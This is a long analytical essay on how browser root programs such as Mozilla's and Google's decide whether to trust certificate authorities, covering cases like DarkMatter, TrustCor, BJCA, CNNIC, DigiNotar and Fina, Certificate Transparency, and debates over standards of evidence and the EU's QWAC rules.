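An older Mozilla page quotes the policy as basing decisions on "the benefits and risks" of including a CA, while a later one quotes only "the risks". Mozilla had dropped the benefits from the policy in 2018, and the 2026 version doesn't include them either. The 2019 explanation therefore matched the policy's text, but the 2022 one apparently did not.

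One possible explanation is that DarkMatter was applying for a place in Mozilla's store and TrustCor already had one. That would fit the criteria written after TrustCor, but the distinction between applicants and existing members is not clear-cut. On the later page, applicants are also asked to explain why their roots need to be in the store, and BJCA submitted a statement of its value in July 2022.

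Google openly compares a CA's value with its risk. It judges value mainly by use, which is much easier to measure than loyalty. Google considers whether the CA is actively issuing certificates, whether those certificates appear on the internet, and whether Chrome relies on them.

### BJCA's application

Mozilla had to apply the new criteria while they were still a draft. In *Public Discussion of BJCA's CA Inclusion Request*, Ben Wilson (2022) invited comments on 30 November 2022, the day Mozilla announced its decision on TrustCor. He had no remaining concerns about BJCA. About three hours later, Kurt Seifried posted an accusation he had found through a Google search.

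In *"Beijing One Pass" Employee Benefits Software Exhibits Spyware Characteristics* (2021), the security company Recorded Future reported that BJCA's software started automatically with Windows, disabled security and backup services, and could record screenshots and keystrokes. One component could open a network port and wait for incoming connections. Employees of one of Recorded Future's clients had installed the software after hearing that their state benefits information would no longer be available on paper. Recorded Future could not confirm why the software behaved this way, and suggested three possible explanations, which were deliberate access to people's devices, careless programming or compliance with Chinese law.

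BJCA denied that the software was spyware. It attributed the suspicious behaviour to a driver from the maker of a USB security token, which it had removed from newer versions, and said the software did not record screenshots or keystrokes. BJCA had also sent the Chinese authorities its own assessment of the software, but refused to show the assessment to Mozilla because it contained confidential information.

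BJCA admitted that the installer added root certificates to Windows without asking the user. Some users had declined them when given the choice, then complained that the software did not work properly. Joel Reardon, who had investigated TrustCor, found it "deeply troubling" that a prospective CA considered consent an unnecessary inconvenience. The roots that BJCA wanted Mozilla to accept belonged to a separate system for the global public, but BJCA controlled both systems.

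Ben Wilson (2023), in *Public Discussion re*, opened a second round of discussion in January to ask about that separation. BJCA said it kept the two systems in different cabinets in one secure room, and that opening a cabinet involved at least four people. This would make it hard for one rogue employee to reach the keys. It is less reassuring if the order comes from senior management, because BJCA's chief executive led the body that supervised both systems. Seifried had already objected that technical barriers are easy to bypass if the people running them are told to do so.

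Wilson also asked about BJCA's ties to the state. Recorded Future had called BJCA a state-owned enterprise. BJCA described itself as an independently operated company listed on the Chinese stock market, and said that no officials had access to its servers or data. Both descriptions can be true, since a state can own shares in a company without having that access.

BJCA said that no Chinese law could currently affect the security of its global system. However, Recorded Future had described China's Cybersecurity Law as allowing security organisations to inspect corporate networks remotely. BJCA promised to tell the browser makers about any conflict with the law and discuss what to do, but it could not keep that promise if the law also required secrecy.

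On 31 January, half an hour after Kathleen Wilson published her draft criteria, Ben Wilson asked BJCA to answer them point by point. In its *Response to CA root inclusion considerations*, BJCA denied any business affiliation with companies engaged in spyware, network monitoring or cyber espionage, and said it did not intend to compromise users' systems. A dishonest company could have written the same thing, but the declaration is still useful because Mozilla can remove a CA for lying. Someone else would first have to discover the lie.

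Ben Wilson found the answers satisfactory and recommended approval on 14 February 2023. Kathleen Wilson still had doubts about the software. On 13 March, she asked whether anyone had seen it damage a system or gain unauthorised access. The next day, she concluded that she had no reasonable grounds to suspect it was malware, and on 16 March she approved the application.

The accusation had weaknesses. Ben Wilson could find only one original report, which other outlets had repeated. Mark Steward, a volunteer, argued that the report relied on automated tests by public malware-analysis services and that much of the behaviour was normal for an installer. For example, Recorded Future had taken a Windows file from April 2021 as a sign that the makers had adapted the software since then, but Steward pointed out that the file showed only that the test computer was up to date. Recorded Future said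 it had verified the software's behaviour independently, but its report relied heavily on such services and on data from its client.

Steward did not declare the software safe. The accusation concerned version 2, but BJCA had supplied a link to version 3, and nobody in the discussion reported examining version 2. Mozilla's approval therefore shows that the evidence against BJCA was too weak to meet Mozilla's standard, but it does not establish what version 2 did.

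### Removals for poor compliance

CAs can also lose browsers' trust without anyone questioning their loyalty. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA, after a series of compliance failures.

The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July 2025 by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google had lost confidence in both because of repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Most of the evidence was in the CAs' own public incident reports. The Taiwanese state is Chunghwa's largest shareholder, but Google did not need to decide whether that mattered.

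The 2026 removals have been even more technical. Chrome set its distrust-after date for Firmaprofesional, the Spanish CA, because of a rule about what a root may be used for. The company chose not to request an exemption or offer a replacement root. Mozilla's list of changes for March and April 2026 included 13 root removals and one distrust-after date for website certificates. Many of these changes appear to be routine retirements of old roots.

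Mozilla and Google now stop trusting a root for websites about 15 years after the CA generated its key, regardless of the CA's conduct. A CA that wants to stay trusted must apply again with a newer key. This gives the root programs a regular opportunity to ask who controls the CA without accusing it of wrongdoing.

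## Whether a captured authority would be caught: threat analysis and measurements

Nobody presented a false certificate as evidence in the disputes over DarkMatter and TrustCor. That is more reassuring if outsiders would be likely to notice a captured CA, meaning one that signs false certificates for a spy.

### Three ways to capture a CA

A government can order a CA on its territory to help it impersonate websites, without owning the CA or bribing its staff. Soghoian and Stamm described this in *Certified Lies* in 2010 and called it the compelled certificate creation attack. The government could demand a certificate for each site, but Soghoian and Stamm thought it would more likely demand an intermediate certificate. The government could then sign as many false certificates as it liked, and the CA would not know for which sites.

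Microsoft's root store at the time included CAs run by the governments of 22 countries and territories. But anyone with a copy of a false certificate from one of these CAs could prove which government had issued it. Other governments, such as those of the United Kingdom and Israel, had no CA in the major stores. A government can avoid both problems by compelling a private company to issue the certificate, although the certificate still points to a country.

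The attack makes the most sense when the government has no easier way to get the data. If it wants a suspect's records from a domestic bank, it can order the bank to hand them over. One of Soghoian and Stamm's examples was an American executive who checks Gmail from a hotel in Finland. The Finnish authorities have no power over Google, but they could compel a Finnish CA and intercept the hotel's connection.

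Their main evidence that governments might be doing this was a device made by Packet Forensics, which had a booth at an invitation-only surveillance conference in Washington in October 2009. The device measured four square inches, and according to the brochure, customers could attach it to a busy network without a noticeable interruption. They could load a genuine key, obtained "potentially by court order", or generate a look-alike. When a journalist called, the company's spokesman first denied that the product worked as advertised. A day later he said the technology was nothing special and that its market was law enforcement.

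Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, thought such products suggested that this kind of surveillance was already commonplace, but Soghoian and Stamm said they had no direct evidence of it. The brochure doesn't prove it, because a customer could have used the device without any CA's help. A look-alike certificate without a trusted signature can still fool people who click past their browser's warning.

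It was also unclear whether American law allowed such an order, since a court would be forcing the CA to lie about who holds a key. One CA prepared for such an order with a "kill switch" that would let it wipe its data centre and move elsewhere.

A CA's owner may want to help a spy, as Mozilla feared with DarkMatter, or a spy may recruit an employee with access to the signing key, a risk Edge raised. A disloyal owner leaves behind company records and former employees, so journalists and researchers have some chance of exposing the disloyalty. Auditors can check that no employee can use a key alone, a restriction that makes a single insider less useful. Neither check helps much against a court order, which can bind an honest company with loyal staff and no tie to the government beyond an address on its territory.

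### What a clean record is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the absence of false certificates is weak evidence. Suppose that 5 percent of CAs are captured. A captured CA has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, because it rarely uses its power and outsiders miss most of what it does. An honest CA has a 99 percent chance, because honest CAs make mistakes too. Out of 2,000 CAs, the result would be:

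| | Captured | Honest | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CAs | 100 | 1,900 | 5 percent |
| Clean record | 90 | 1,881 | 4.6 percent |
| Known false certificate | 10 | 19 | 34 percent |

A clean record lowers the probability that a CA is captured only from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent, because honest and captured CAs are almost equally likely to have one. A false certificate is much more informative, although most CAs that sign one in this example are honest.

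Ten clean years may be no better evidence than one, because a CA that a government is saving for an emergency will stay clean in all ten. The years are therefore not separate tests. If they were, and each had the same odds, ten clean years would bring the suspicion down to about 2 percent.

### Who holds the keys

Replacing the invented 5 percent with a real figure would require knowing who controls each CA, which is hard to establish. In *What's in a Name?*, Ma, Mason and colleagues studied the 366 root and 3,447 intermediate CA certificates that Microsoft, Apple or Mozilla trusted in July 2020. The names in the certificates suggested 685 owners, but the CCADB, the root programs' shared database, listed only 132, four of which accounted for half of the certificates.

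CAs supply the database's information themselves, and its owner field shows who does the paperwork rather than who holds the keys. Ma and colleagues therefore looked for signs of shared operation. Certificates made with the same software and settings tend to have the same fine structure, so the researchers compared 2.9 billion of them, along with the CAs' servers and audit reports. They corrected the operator of 241 CA certificates and named an operator for 651 others. When they tested the method on cases from Mozilla's bug reports, it made no wrong matches but detected less than a third of the issuers.

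In 2015 WoSign, a Chinese CA, secretly completed its purchase of StartCom, a CA in Israel. If the root programs had later distrusted only WoSign, it could have kept signing certificates through StartCom. Comparing certificates can reveal that two CAs have merged their systems, but not that an owner or a government is giving orders to a CA whose systems it has left unchanged.

Root stores also differ in whom they admit. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) found that Microsoft's store averaged about 247 roots over the years studied, compared with 153 for Apple's and 122 for Mozilla's. Microsoft trusted 30 roots that none of the other major programs had ever trusted for websites. Eleven of these had failed to get into Mozilla's store, including roots of the Brazilian, South Korean and Tunisian governments. Mozilla had turned down two of those three governments because of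 secret or poorly disclosed subordinate CAs. Mozilla's list has stayed about the same size since then, with 144 roots in August 2023 according to *TLS Trust Anchor Identifiers* (2024), a draft internet standard from the IETF.

More governments could get a false certificate than have their own roots, because a state can also compel the private CAs on its territory. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) examined the certificates of about 232,000 popular sites, looked up in February 2025. CAs based in the United States had issued 77.8 percent of those for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and 75.9 percent of those for the European Union.

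This concentration gives American CAs the power to cut off foreign sites, as happened to many Russian sites when western CAs revoked their certificates during the war in Ukraine. It matters less for impersonation, because any trusted CA can sign for any site, but it would make a false certificate from an American CA less conspicuous. Soghoian and Stamm had built a Firefox add-on that recorded the country of each site's CA and warned the user if the country changed. The add-on could not detect a false certificate issued by an American CA under an American order if the site already used an American CA, as most sites in the 2025 study did.

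After a false certificate is discovered, how long users remain exposed depends on their software. Microsoft quickly blocked the intermediate that CNNIC had given to MCS, but according to Ma and colleagues, it trusted CNNIC's roots until February 2020, almost five years after the incident in Cairo. Debian and Ubuntu, Linux systems that copy Mozilla's list, kept the roots until April 2018. Their copies could mark a root only as trusted or not and could not include Mozilla's distrust-after date, so for three years they presumably accepted new CNNIC certificates that Firefox rejected.

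### Interception that people have observed

*Analyzing forged SSL certificates in the wild* also looked for interception itself, by checking which certificate the visitor's computer had received in more than 3 million connections to Facebook. About 0.2 percent were forged. Most of the forgeries came from antivirus software and company filters, and a few from malware.

The best-known attack with publicly trusted certificates was on DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Hackers broke into it in the summer of 2011 and signed hundreds of false certificates, including one that worked for all of Google's main sites. The security firm Fox-IT estimated the number of victims from DigiNotar's server logs, which recorded the IP addresses of browsers that checked whether the Google certificate was still valid. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 addresses, more than 99 percent of them in Iran.

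The hackers had created the Google certificate on 10 July. It became public at the end of August, after an Iranian Chrome user asked on Google's help forum about a warning. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier and kept it secret. Mozilla released an update that removed DigiNotar's root on 29 August, and Apple followed on 9 September.

Kazakhstan's government acted more openly in July 2019, when telephone and internet companies told their customers to install a government root certificate that would let the state intercept encrypted traffic without setting off warnings. Researchers at Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, tested connections from inside the country and from abroad, looking for certificates that led back to the new root. They found that the system targeted 37 domains, mainly social media and communication services, on connections through the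 largest carrier, Kazakhtelecom. The system ran on and off for 21 days. Google and Mozilla then blocked the root, so that Chrome and Firefox would reject it even on computers where the user had installed it.

Neither case involved a trusted CA that chose to help a government. Hackers obtained DigiNotar's signature without its consent, and Kazakhstan had to ask its citizens to install a root certificate. This suggests that willing CAs are hard to find, but it is weak evidence that none exist, because both operations triggered warnings in at least one user's browser, and a false certificate from a captured CA normally would not.

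### What Certificate Transparency changes

In 2010, a false certificate might go only to the victim's browser. Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency (CT) now require receipts from at least two log operators, who promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours.

Chrome and Apple began requiring Certificate Transparency in 2018. Desktop Firefox also requires it, and Firefox for Android has done so since version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). Treitz's *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) found that Edge and Brave enforce it too. Firefox bases its list of trusted logs on Chrome's (transparency.dev, *CT in Firefox*), so Google largely decides which logs both browsers trust.

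Someone still has to check a certificate after it is published in a log. Monitoring services read the logs and alert their customers to new certificates, but they need the site's owner to tell them which ones are false.

CT also shifts some trust from CAs to log operators. Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test whether people could always identify the CA responsible for a false certificate. They could if the log operators and the monitor were honest. A dishonest log operator could issue a receipt and then hide the certificate from the monitor. Browsers don't check for this, partly because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting.

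To hide a certificate from someone who reads every log, an attacker would need help from at least two of the seven or eight log operators that each browser trusts. A government with a CA and two log operators on its territory could try to compel all three.

Chrome partly remedies this by letting users opt in to sending Google a random sample of the certificates and receipts they receive, which Google checks against the logs. Treitz proved that with such reports, the system no longer depends on honest log operators. The proof covers only certificates that users report, and it assumes that the monitor acts on what it finds.

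### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The Croatian CA Fina unintentionally tested this system. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina signed 12 certificates for the company's IP address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing and blamed an error in entering the IP address. It revoked several within minutes, but one remained valid for 103 days.

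Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, where anyone could have seen them. The first public notice in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security problems, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September, a message to a mailing list reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. By the next morning, Fina had revoked all the certificates.

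Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice, because it runs CT logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But the service did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, and Cloudflare had not built a good enough filter to screen out the many legitimate certificates. Because so many alerts were false alarms, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

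Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's mailing list about three of the certificates that were still valid. Within about a day, other participants had also found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle, and several for addresses that exist only on private networks.

Fina was never in the stores of Mozilla, Apple or Google, but Microsoft trusted it. Cloudflare considered the discovery lucky, because most programs for encrypted domain lookups don't require CT. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, such programs could still have accepted them on Windows.

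Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. It checked old routing records for attempts to divert its traffic from a distance and found none. But it had no reliable way to detect an attacker already between a user and its servers, a position that a government has inside its own borders.

The time it took to notice false certificates has varied widely:

| CA | How people noticed | Time taken |
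|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Chrome warned a user in Iran | About seven weeks from the signing of the Google certificate |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Chrome alerted Google | The day of the engineer's browsing |
| Fina, 2024 to 2025 | Someone read the public logs | 561 days from the first certificate |

Chrome's pinned keys for Google's sites exposed the first two. Certificate Transparency (CT) offers some protection to every site, but an owner who doesn't watch the logs may not learn of an unauthorized certificate for a year and a half.

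### How far logging can replace judgement

CT makes a secret court order harder to carry out, because a CA would have to publish the false certificate before the major browsers would accept it. A government could avoid this by targeting software that doesn't check for CT receipts. Android 16, for example, lets app makers choose whether to check for them, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*.

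Firefox also requires receipts only for certificates that lead back to a root in Mozilla's program (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). CT therefore doesn't expose interception that uses a root someone has added to the user's computer, as in Kazakhstan. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rusted Anchors*, collected 1.17 million roots from volunteers' computers that were not in the public root stores, and identified 5,005 organisations that held them.

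Email and software certificates are a further gap, since Reardon knew of no comparable logs for them in 2022. A spy with a false email certificate can sign messages in someone else's name, and a false software certificate can make malware appear to come from a reputable company. For these uses, a root program has to rely much more on its judgement of the CA.

Even in a browser that enforces CT, a certificate can work before it appears in a log. Log operators usually have 24 hours to add it, and a spy could copy one person's mailbox in that time. The CA might lose its place in the root stores afterwards, but a government could accept losing one small CA. The CA could also say that a test had gone wrong. Fina and CNNIC both gave that explanation, perhaps truthfully, but nobody can tell from the logs whether it is true.

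Logging is therefore a better defence against interception that lasts for weeks, at sites whose owners monitor the logs, than against a single quick operation. It may also do more to protect users than to help a root program judge its CAs. In the earlier example, if logging cut a captured CA's chance of a clean record from 90 percent to 20 percent, a clean record would lower the estimated probability that the CA is captured from 5 percent to about 1 percent. This assumes that the CA keeps signing false certificates despite the logs. If the logs deter it, users are safer for now, but its clean record is still almost no evidence of what it would do for a target worth getting caught for.

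## How much proof root programs should need, and whether they treat operators alike

A captured CA can keep a clean record for years, so a root program that waits for a false certificate may act only after someone has been spied on. If it acts earlier, it has to rely on other evidence and may ruin an honest company.

### From false certificates to company ties

In 2010 Mozilla asked CNNIC's critics for a false certificate as evidence. In 2015 it had several, but it would not act on mere "assertions" that CNNIC worked for the Chinese military. In 2019 Mozilla considered credible news reports enough to exclude DarkMatter, and in 2022 it considered documented ties to a malware distributor enough to remove TrustCor.

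The bigger change across these cases was in whose behaviour Mozilla considered, although they can also look like a steady fall in the amount of proof it needed. With CNNIC, Mozilla considered only what the CA had done with its signing power. With DarkMatter, it also considered what the CA's parent group had reportedly done to people's phones. With TrustCor, it considered the behaviour of a separate company that had shared officers with the CA. The proof against TrustCor in 2022 was in some ways better than the proof against DarkMatter in 2019, because much of it was public, while most of the witnesses against DarkMatter were anonymous.

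TeliaSonera, a Nordic telephone company, also benefited from the older rule that had helped CNNIC. When it applied to renew its root, objectors brought up its part in government interception. In the DarkMatter discussion that Thayer opened, Ryan Sleevi recalled that Mozilla had set such concerns aside for both companies because its written policy did not cover them. Kathleen Wilson had said at the time that approving TeliaSonera implied no opinion of its owner's conduct in other businesses.

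### The case for judging conduct alone

Matthew Hardeman, who opposed excluding DarkMatter, compared admission to a root program with getting a credit score. In the United States, a formula turns a person's borrowing and repayment history into a number, and a loan officer who dislikes the applicant can't change it. Kathleen Wilson understood Hardeman to mean that Mozilla should remove bias from its decisions. Published criteria for CAs could work the same way. Applicants would know in advance what to do, and outsiders could check whether a refusal was justified.

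Hardeman also thought a discretionary refusal would expose Mozilla to accusations of favouritism. Another participant asked whether Mozilla would next distrust CAs with links to right-wing parties. Nobody had proposed that, but if a root program accepts affiliation as evidence, governments and campaigners have a reason to lobby it.

DigiCert had a similar reason for refusing to revoke DarkMatter's intermediates on allegations alone. Jeremy Rowley said the company gave governments and trademark owners the same answer, so that nobody could use DigiCert against unpopular websites.

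News reports can also be wrong. Hardeman and Sleevi both mentioned a Bloomberg story about spying implants in Supermicro hardware, which they doubted even though Bloomberg is a respected outlet.

Another objection is that judging certificate authorities by their owners rewards owners who hide. Hardeman described a company in which six shareholders hold 10 percent each and all act for the same person, who would secretly control 60 percent. Even senior managers might not know. In the Tor Project's *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs*, a Tor Browser contributor argued that companies could fairly easily obtain intermediate certificates under other names, so blocking one was "likely pointless, other than making a political statement".

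A careful spy could probably defeat an ownership test, but as the TrustCor case showed, not every operator is careful.

The main weakness of a conduct-only rule is that root programs can act only after someone has been harmed and someone has noticed. Hardeman suggested strengthening the rule by holding individuals accountable. Each CA would give the root programs the names of everyone with privileged access to its keys. Anyone who knowingly helped to make a false certificate would be banned for life from working for a trusted CA, unless they immediately reported that someone had forced them.

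Jakob Bohm, another participant, called this "disastrously bad". He thought staff would hide their CA's mistakes for fear of becoming unemployable, and that criminals could use a published list to choose whom to kidnap or blackmail. Hardeman's ban covered only intentional acts, which weakens the first objection. Keeping the list private could address the second, though the root programs would then have to protect it.

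### The case for a guarantor's caution

Wilson preferred to compare Mozilla to someone who guarantees another person's loan. The analogy works because a root program lacks most of a lender's protections, such as charging a risky borrower more interest or demanding collateral. If a CA betrays it, the root program gets nothing back. It can only prevent further interception and can't undo the exposure of messages that a spy has already read using a false certificate.

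The comparison with a guarantor is imperfect in two ways. A root program can limit its exposure somewhat by confining a CA to certain domains or letting it operate only under another CA's control. It also mostly risks its users' privacy, whereas a guarantor risks its own money. This second difference is a reason for more caution, since people tend to be less careful when others bear the losses.

Wilson applied the analogy to her own decision on CNNIC. She wrote that if she had thought of Mozilla as CNNIC's guarantor, the public's concerns would have let her say she was "not confident that CNNIC would continue to fulfill their commitments". Saying so could have prevented the trouble in 2015.

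This is partly hindsight, since a refusal in 2010 would have kept out a careless CA, but for reasons that later events did not confirm. The same caution would presumably have kept out TeliaSonera, and in 2019 Wilson knew of no evidence that TeliaSonera had ever knowingly issued a false certificate. Two cases, one of which went badly, are too few to show how well such accusations predict a CA's behaviour.

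A better argument for discretion is that Mozilla never used a fixed formula like a credit score. Sleevi pointed out that audits are themselves opinions, and that Mozilla did not remove every CA that broke a rule. According to Sleevi, Frank Hecker, who wrote the first version of the policy, had wanted a transparent way to make decisions rather than an abstract checklist. In the final decision, Thayer wrote that Mozilla would refuse most applicants if it applied its existing criteria rigidly.

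CAs that rely on Mozilla's discretion to forgive their faults can't easily object to discretion in principle. But this doesn't answer Hardeman's worry about prejudice, because Mozilla could also forgive some CAs more readily than others.

### What each mistake costs

How much proof to demand depends on the harm from excluding a loyal CA and the harm from trusting a disloyal one. Call the first harm *E*, the second *W*, and the probability that the CA is disloyal *p*. Excluding the CA does less harm on average than trusting it if *pW* > (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently if *p* > *E*/(*E* + *W*).

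The figures below are invented. *W* is the same in every row because any unconstrained CA can sign certificates for any site, however small its own business.

| CA | *E* | *W* | Exclude if the probability of disloyalty is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with few customers | 1 | 50 | 2 percent |
| Established CA with many customers | 10 | 50 | 17 percent |
| CA on which much of the web depends | 50 | 50 | 50 percent |

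A suspicion that justifies rejecting a new certificate authority may therefore be far too weak to justify removing a large one already in the program. This is a reason for Mozilla to treat applicants and existing members differently, even if it has the same evidence about both.

Taken literally, though, the first row would close the root store to small applicants. If 5 percent of all CAs were captured, as in the earlier invented example, every small applicant would be over the limit before anyone had accused it of anything. Thayer came close to accepting this during the discussion, when he said a stronger argument against DarkMatter was that there were already plenty of CAs, so Mozilla had no good reason to take a risk on one it lacked confidence in. But a newcomer's current size can understate what the web would lose without it, as was true of Let's Encrypt, which gives certificates away,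 when it was new.

Wrongly excluding a CA harms different people than wrongly trusting one. If Mozilla wrongly excludes a CA, the CA may lose its whole business, its customers have to replace their certificates, and visitors to their sites may see error pages. DigitalTrust added that the UAE would have to depend on a foreign country or company to protect its citizens. Rescorla's committee answered that Emiratis did not appear to have trouble getting certificates. That was true in 2020, but Western CAs later revoked certificates for many Russian sites during the war in Ukraine, so a country has practical reasons, as well as pride, for wanting its own CA.

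If Mozilla wrongly trusts a CA, the harm falls on the people a spy chooses to target. They may never find out, and they have no practical way to recover what they lost. The committee's ruling quoted Reuters on Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist who received a ten-year prison sentence after a secret trial. Project Raven had hacked him without needing a false certificate, but a state might use one against someone like him.

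A browser maker that wrongly excludes a CA, or wrongly trusts one, suffers little beyond damage to its reputation. It can readmit an excluded CA, at least in principle, but nobody can undo an interception. For a small CA, however, readmission after a year or two may come too late to save the company.

### Were similar operators treated alike?

DigitalTrust demanded that Mozilla disclose its new standard and apply it "symmetrically" to every CA already in the root store. In its view, this would mean removing any CA that served a national function, worked closely with governments to secure the internet, or was associated with cybersecurity work. That is a much broader standard than Mozilla's decision implied, because Mozilla based the decision on reports of spying and hacking, not on DarkMatter's role in the national certificate system.

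DigitalTrust made a narrower and better demand in its appeal, asking Mozilla to start a distrust discussion about every CA with ties to offensive security or surveillance. It complained that Mozilla had never done so for the others. In its ruling, the committee rejected the charge of discrimination without discussing any of those other CAs.

The American investment firm Francisco Partners for a time owned both NSO, the Israeli spyware maker, and Comodo's large CA business, later renamed Sectigo. This shared ownership began before the EFF warned in 2019 that admitting DarkMatter would help companies such as NSO "worm their way in".

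Sleevi replied that Comodo and NSO were distinct businesses with a common investor, while DarkMatter's carefully worded denials left large loopholes. This distinction was fair in March 2019 but became less clear in July, when Thayer held that common ownership made the separation of DarkMatter's own businesses unconvincing. By that reasoning, Francisco Partners' ownership of NSO should at least have prompted questions about Comodo.

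The two cases still differed, because reporters had placed the hacking team inside DarkMatter itself, working for the government whose national certificates the company also managed. Nobody in the discussion suggested that NSO's staff had anything to do with Comodo. Mozilla could reasonably have decided the two cases differently, but examining only one is harder to justify.

Symantec bought Blue Coat, which made equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic. Sleevi says that people worried Blue Coat might get access to Symantec's signing keys, and that Symantec assured them it would not. DarkMatter gave a similar assurance about its own security business, with less success, but it was accused of hacking activists for a state, which is much more serious than inspecting traffic on a company's network. Symantec later lost the root programs' trust for unrelated reasons.

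Telia, formerly TeliaSonera, applied again, and Mozilla's Ben Wilson opened a public discussion in December 2021, more than two years after the DarkMatter decision. He then announced that Mozilla intended to approve the request despite three open compliance incidents. Unlike DarkMatter, Telia was already a member with a long record, which explains some of the difference in treatment. Still, Mozilla kept a Nordic company once accused of helping governments with interception after refusing to admit an Emirati company accused of hacking.

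### China and the United States

Chinese critics had made a similar complaint in 2015. In *SANS NewsBites Vol. 17 Num. 026*, an exchange on a mailing list for CAs and browser makers, Richard Wang (2015) of WoSign, a Chinese CA, argued that browsers should treat western and Chinese CAs the same. He pointed out that Comodo and TurkTrust had also issued false certificates for Google and kept their roots. Sleevi, who worked for Google, replied that nationality played no part and referred Wang to Mozilla's findings. About two hours later, Wang wrote that he had read them carefully and found them clear.

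Trustwave, the American CA that Mozilla let off in 2012, would have been a stronger example for Wang than TurkTrust, which is not western. The rules were less clear then, but a Chinese CA had reason to notice that an American one had benefited from that.

Google was not a neutral judge of CNNIC either. AFP's *China blasts Google security move as 'unacceptable'* (2015) reported that Google had withdrawn from China in 2010 over censorship, and that Beijing had fully blocked Gmail the year before the CNNIC incident. The false certificates were also for Google's own domains. These facts help explain the suspicion, but they don't weaken the technical evidence, which Mozilla assessed separately.

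The United States is a harder case. Hardeman noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all ran trusted CAs, did significant business with the US government and had to obey its laws. Nobody accused them of misusing their roots.

Alex Gaynor replied that a company's contracts with the government did not change the government's legal power over it. Gaynor doubted that an American court could force a CA to sign a false certificate, and argued that American intelligence agencies answered to the law and to elected leaders, unlike those of the UAE, an autocratic monarchy. In response, Nick Lamb cited the US Senate's report on torture and said none of the officials responsible had faced justice. Lamb thought users needed protection from both governments.

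Lamb showed that legal limits can fail, but not that they fail equally often in both countries. The possibility of a government order can't disqualify a CA on its own, because every CA is in some country and all of them would be excluded. Mozilla needed more specific evidence, which it had for DarkMatter in the reports of Project Raven. Hardeman had nothing comparable about the certificate businesses of the three American companies.

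The TrustCor case counts against the idea that browser makers simply favour the United States. Four root programs, three of them run by large American technology companies, stopped trusting TrustCor despite its apparent links to an American surveillance contractor. Mozilla's approval of BJCA, a Chinese CA accused of distributing spyware, is also hard to explain by simple bias.

But TrustCor was small, so removing it caused little disruption, and Mozilla's stated reasons did not concern American agencies. The case therefore shows that an American connection does not protect a minor CA, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if similar evidence emerged against an American CA with millions of customers.

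Even a root program with no national prejudice would be slower to remove such a CA, because *E* would be much larger. Since the largest CAs are mostly American, a neutral policy of avoiding disruption favours American companies in practice. This may be the most defensible version of the complaint about uneven treatment, and better rules of evidence would not fix it.

### Who should judge?

Browser makers have good reasons to want to decide which CAs to trust, since a disloyal CA harms their users and they can block one within days. But European Signature Dialog (2023), a group of European certificate providers, objected that some browser makers also issue certificates, so they compete with the companies they judge. This is true of Google, although the European providers had a commercial interest in saying so.

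Mozilla does not sell certificates, but employees of other browser makers and CAs take part in its discussions. When DigitalTrust objected to this in its appeal, the committee replied that participants only advise and Mozilla's own staff decide. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about participants, but it also means DigitalTrust never got a hearing from anyone outside Mozilla.

The European Union has tried to give governments a larger role in deciding which CAs browsers accept. Article 45 of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification, concerns qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which are meant to tell visitors which person or company is behind a website. Educated Guesswork's *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?* explained that the revised article would require browsers to accept QWACs from any CA that an EU member state had approved. It also criticized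 how much of the debate took place in private or through press releases.

In *Internet Impact Brief*, written for Mozilla and the Internet Society, Erwin, Gahnberg and colleagues (2021) said the proposal could let governments force browsers to accept CAs even if those CAs didn't follow good security practice. Mozilla said it would have to suspend the root store policies that protected its users. OpenSSF (2023), an open-source security group, co-signed an industry statement warning that browsers might have to recognise CAs that root programs had refused, or had removed after repeated failures.

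Supporters thought these fears were exaggerated. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit and colleagues, 2025) reports that some called the critics' arguments disinformation. In a talk, Mozilla (2022) said it had denied one QWAC provider's application, while four providers had withdrawn, seven were still in the process and 20 had not applied. These numbers make it hard to argue that Mozilla was shutting Europeans out, although a slow and demanding process may have discouraged some of the 20.

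The revised article has been EU law since May 2024, so in 2026 the dispute is about how browsers must carry it out. The technical rules took longer, and in October 2025 the German industry association Bitkom was still commenting on the European Commission's draft of them (Bitkom, 2025).

Bitkom's comments also describe the exception in Article 45a, which lets a browser maker take necessary and proportionate precautions if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, or about the integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. This is close to Hardeman's standard. Google's evidence against CNNIC in 2015 would have met it easily. The reports about DarkMatter probably would not have, since they concerned hacked phones and identified no suspect certificate. Mozilla's case against TrustCor would have had the same difficulty.

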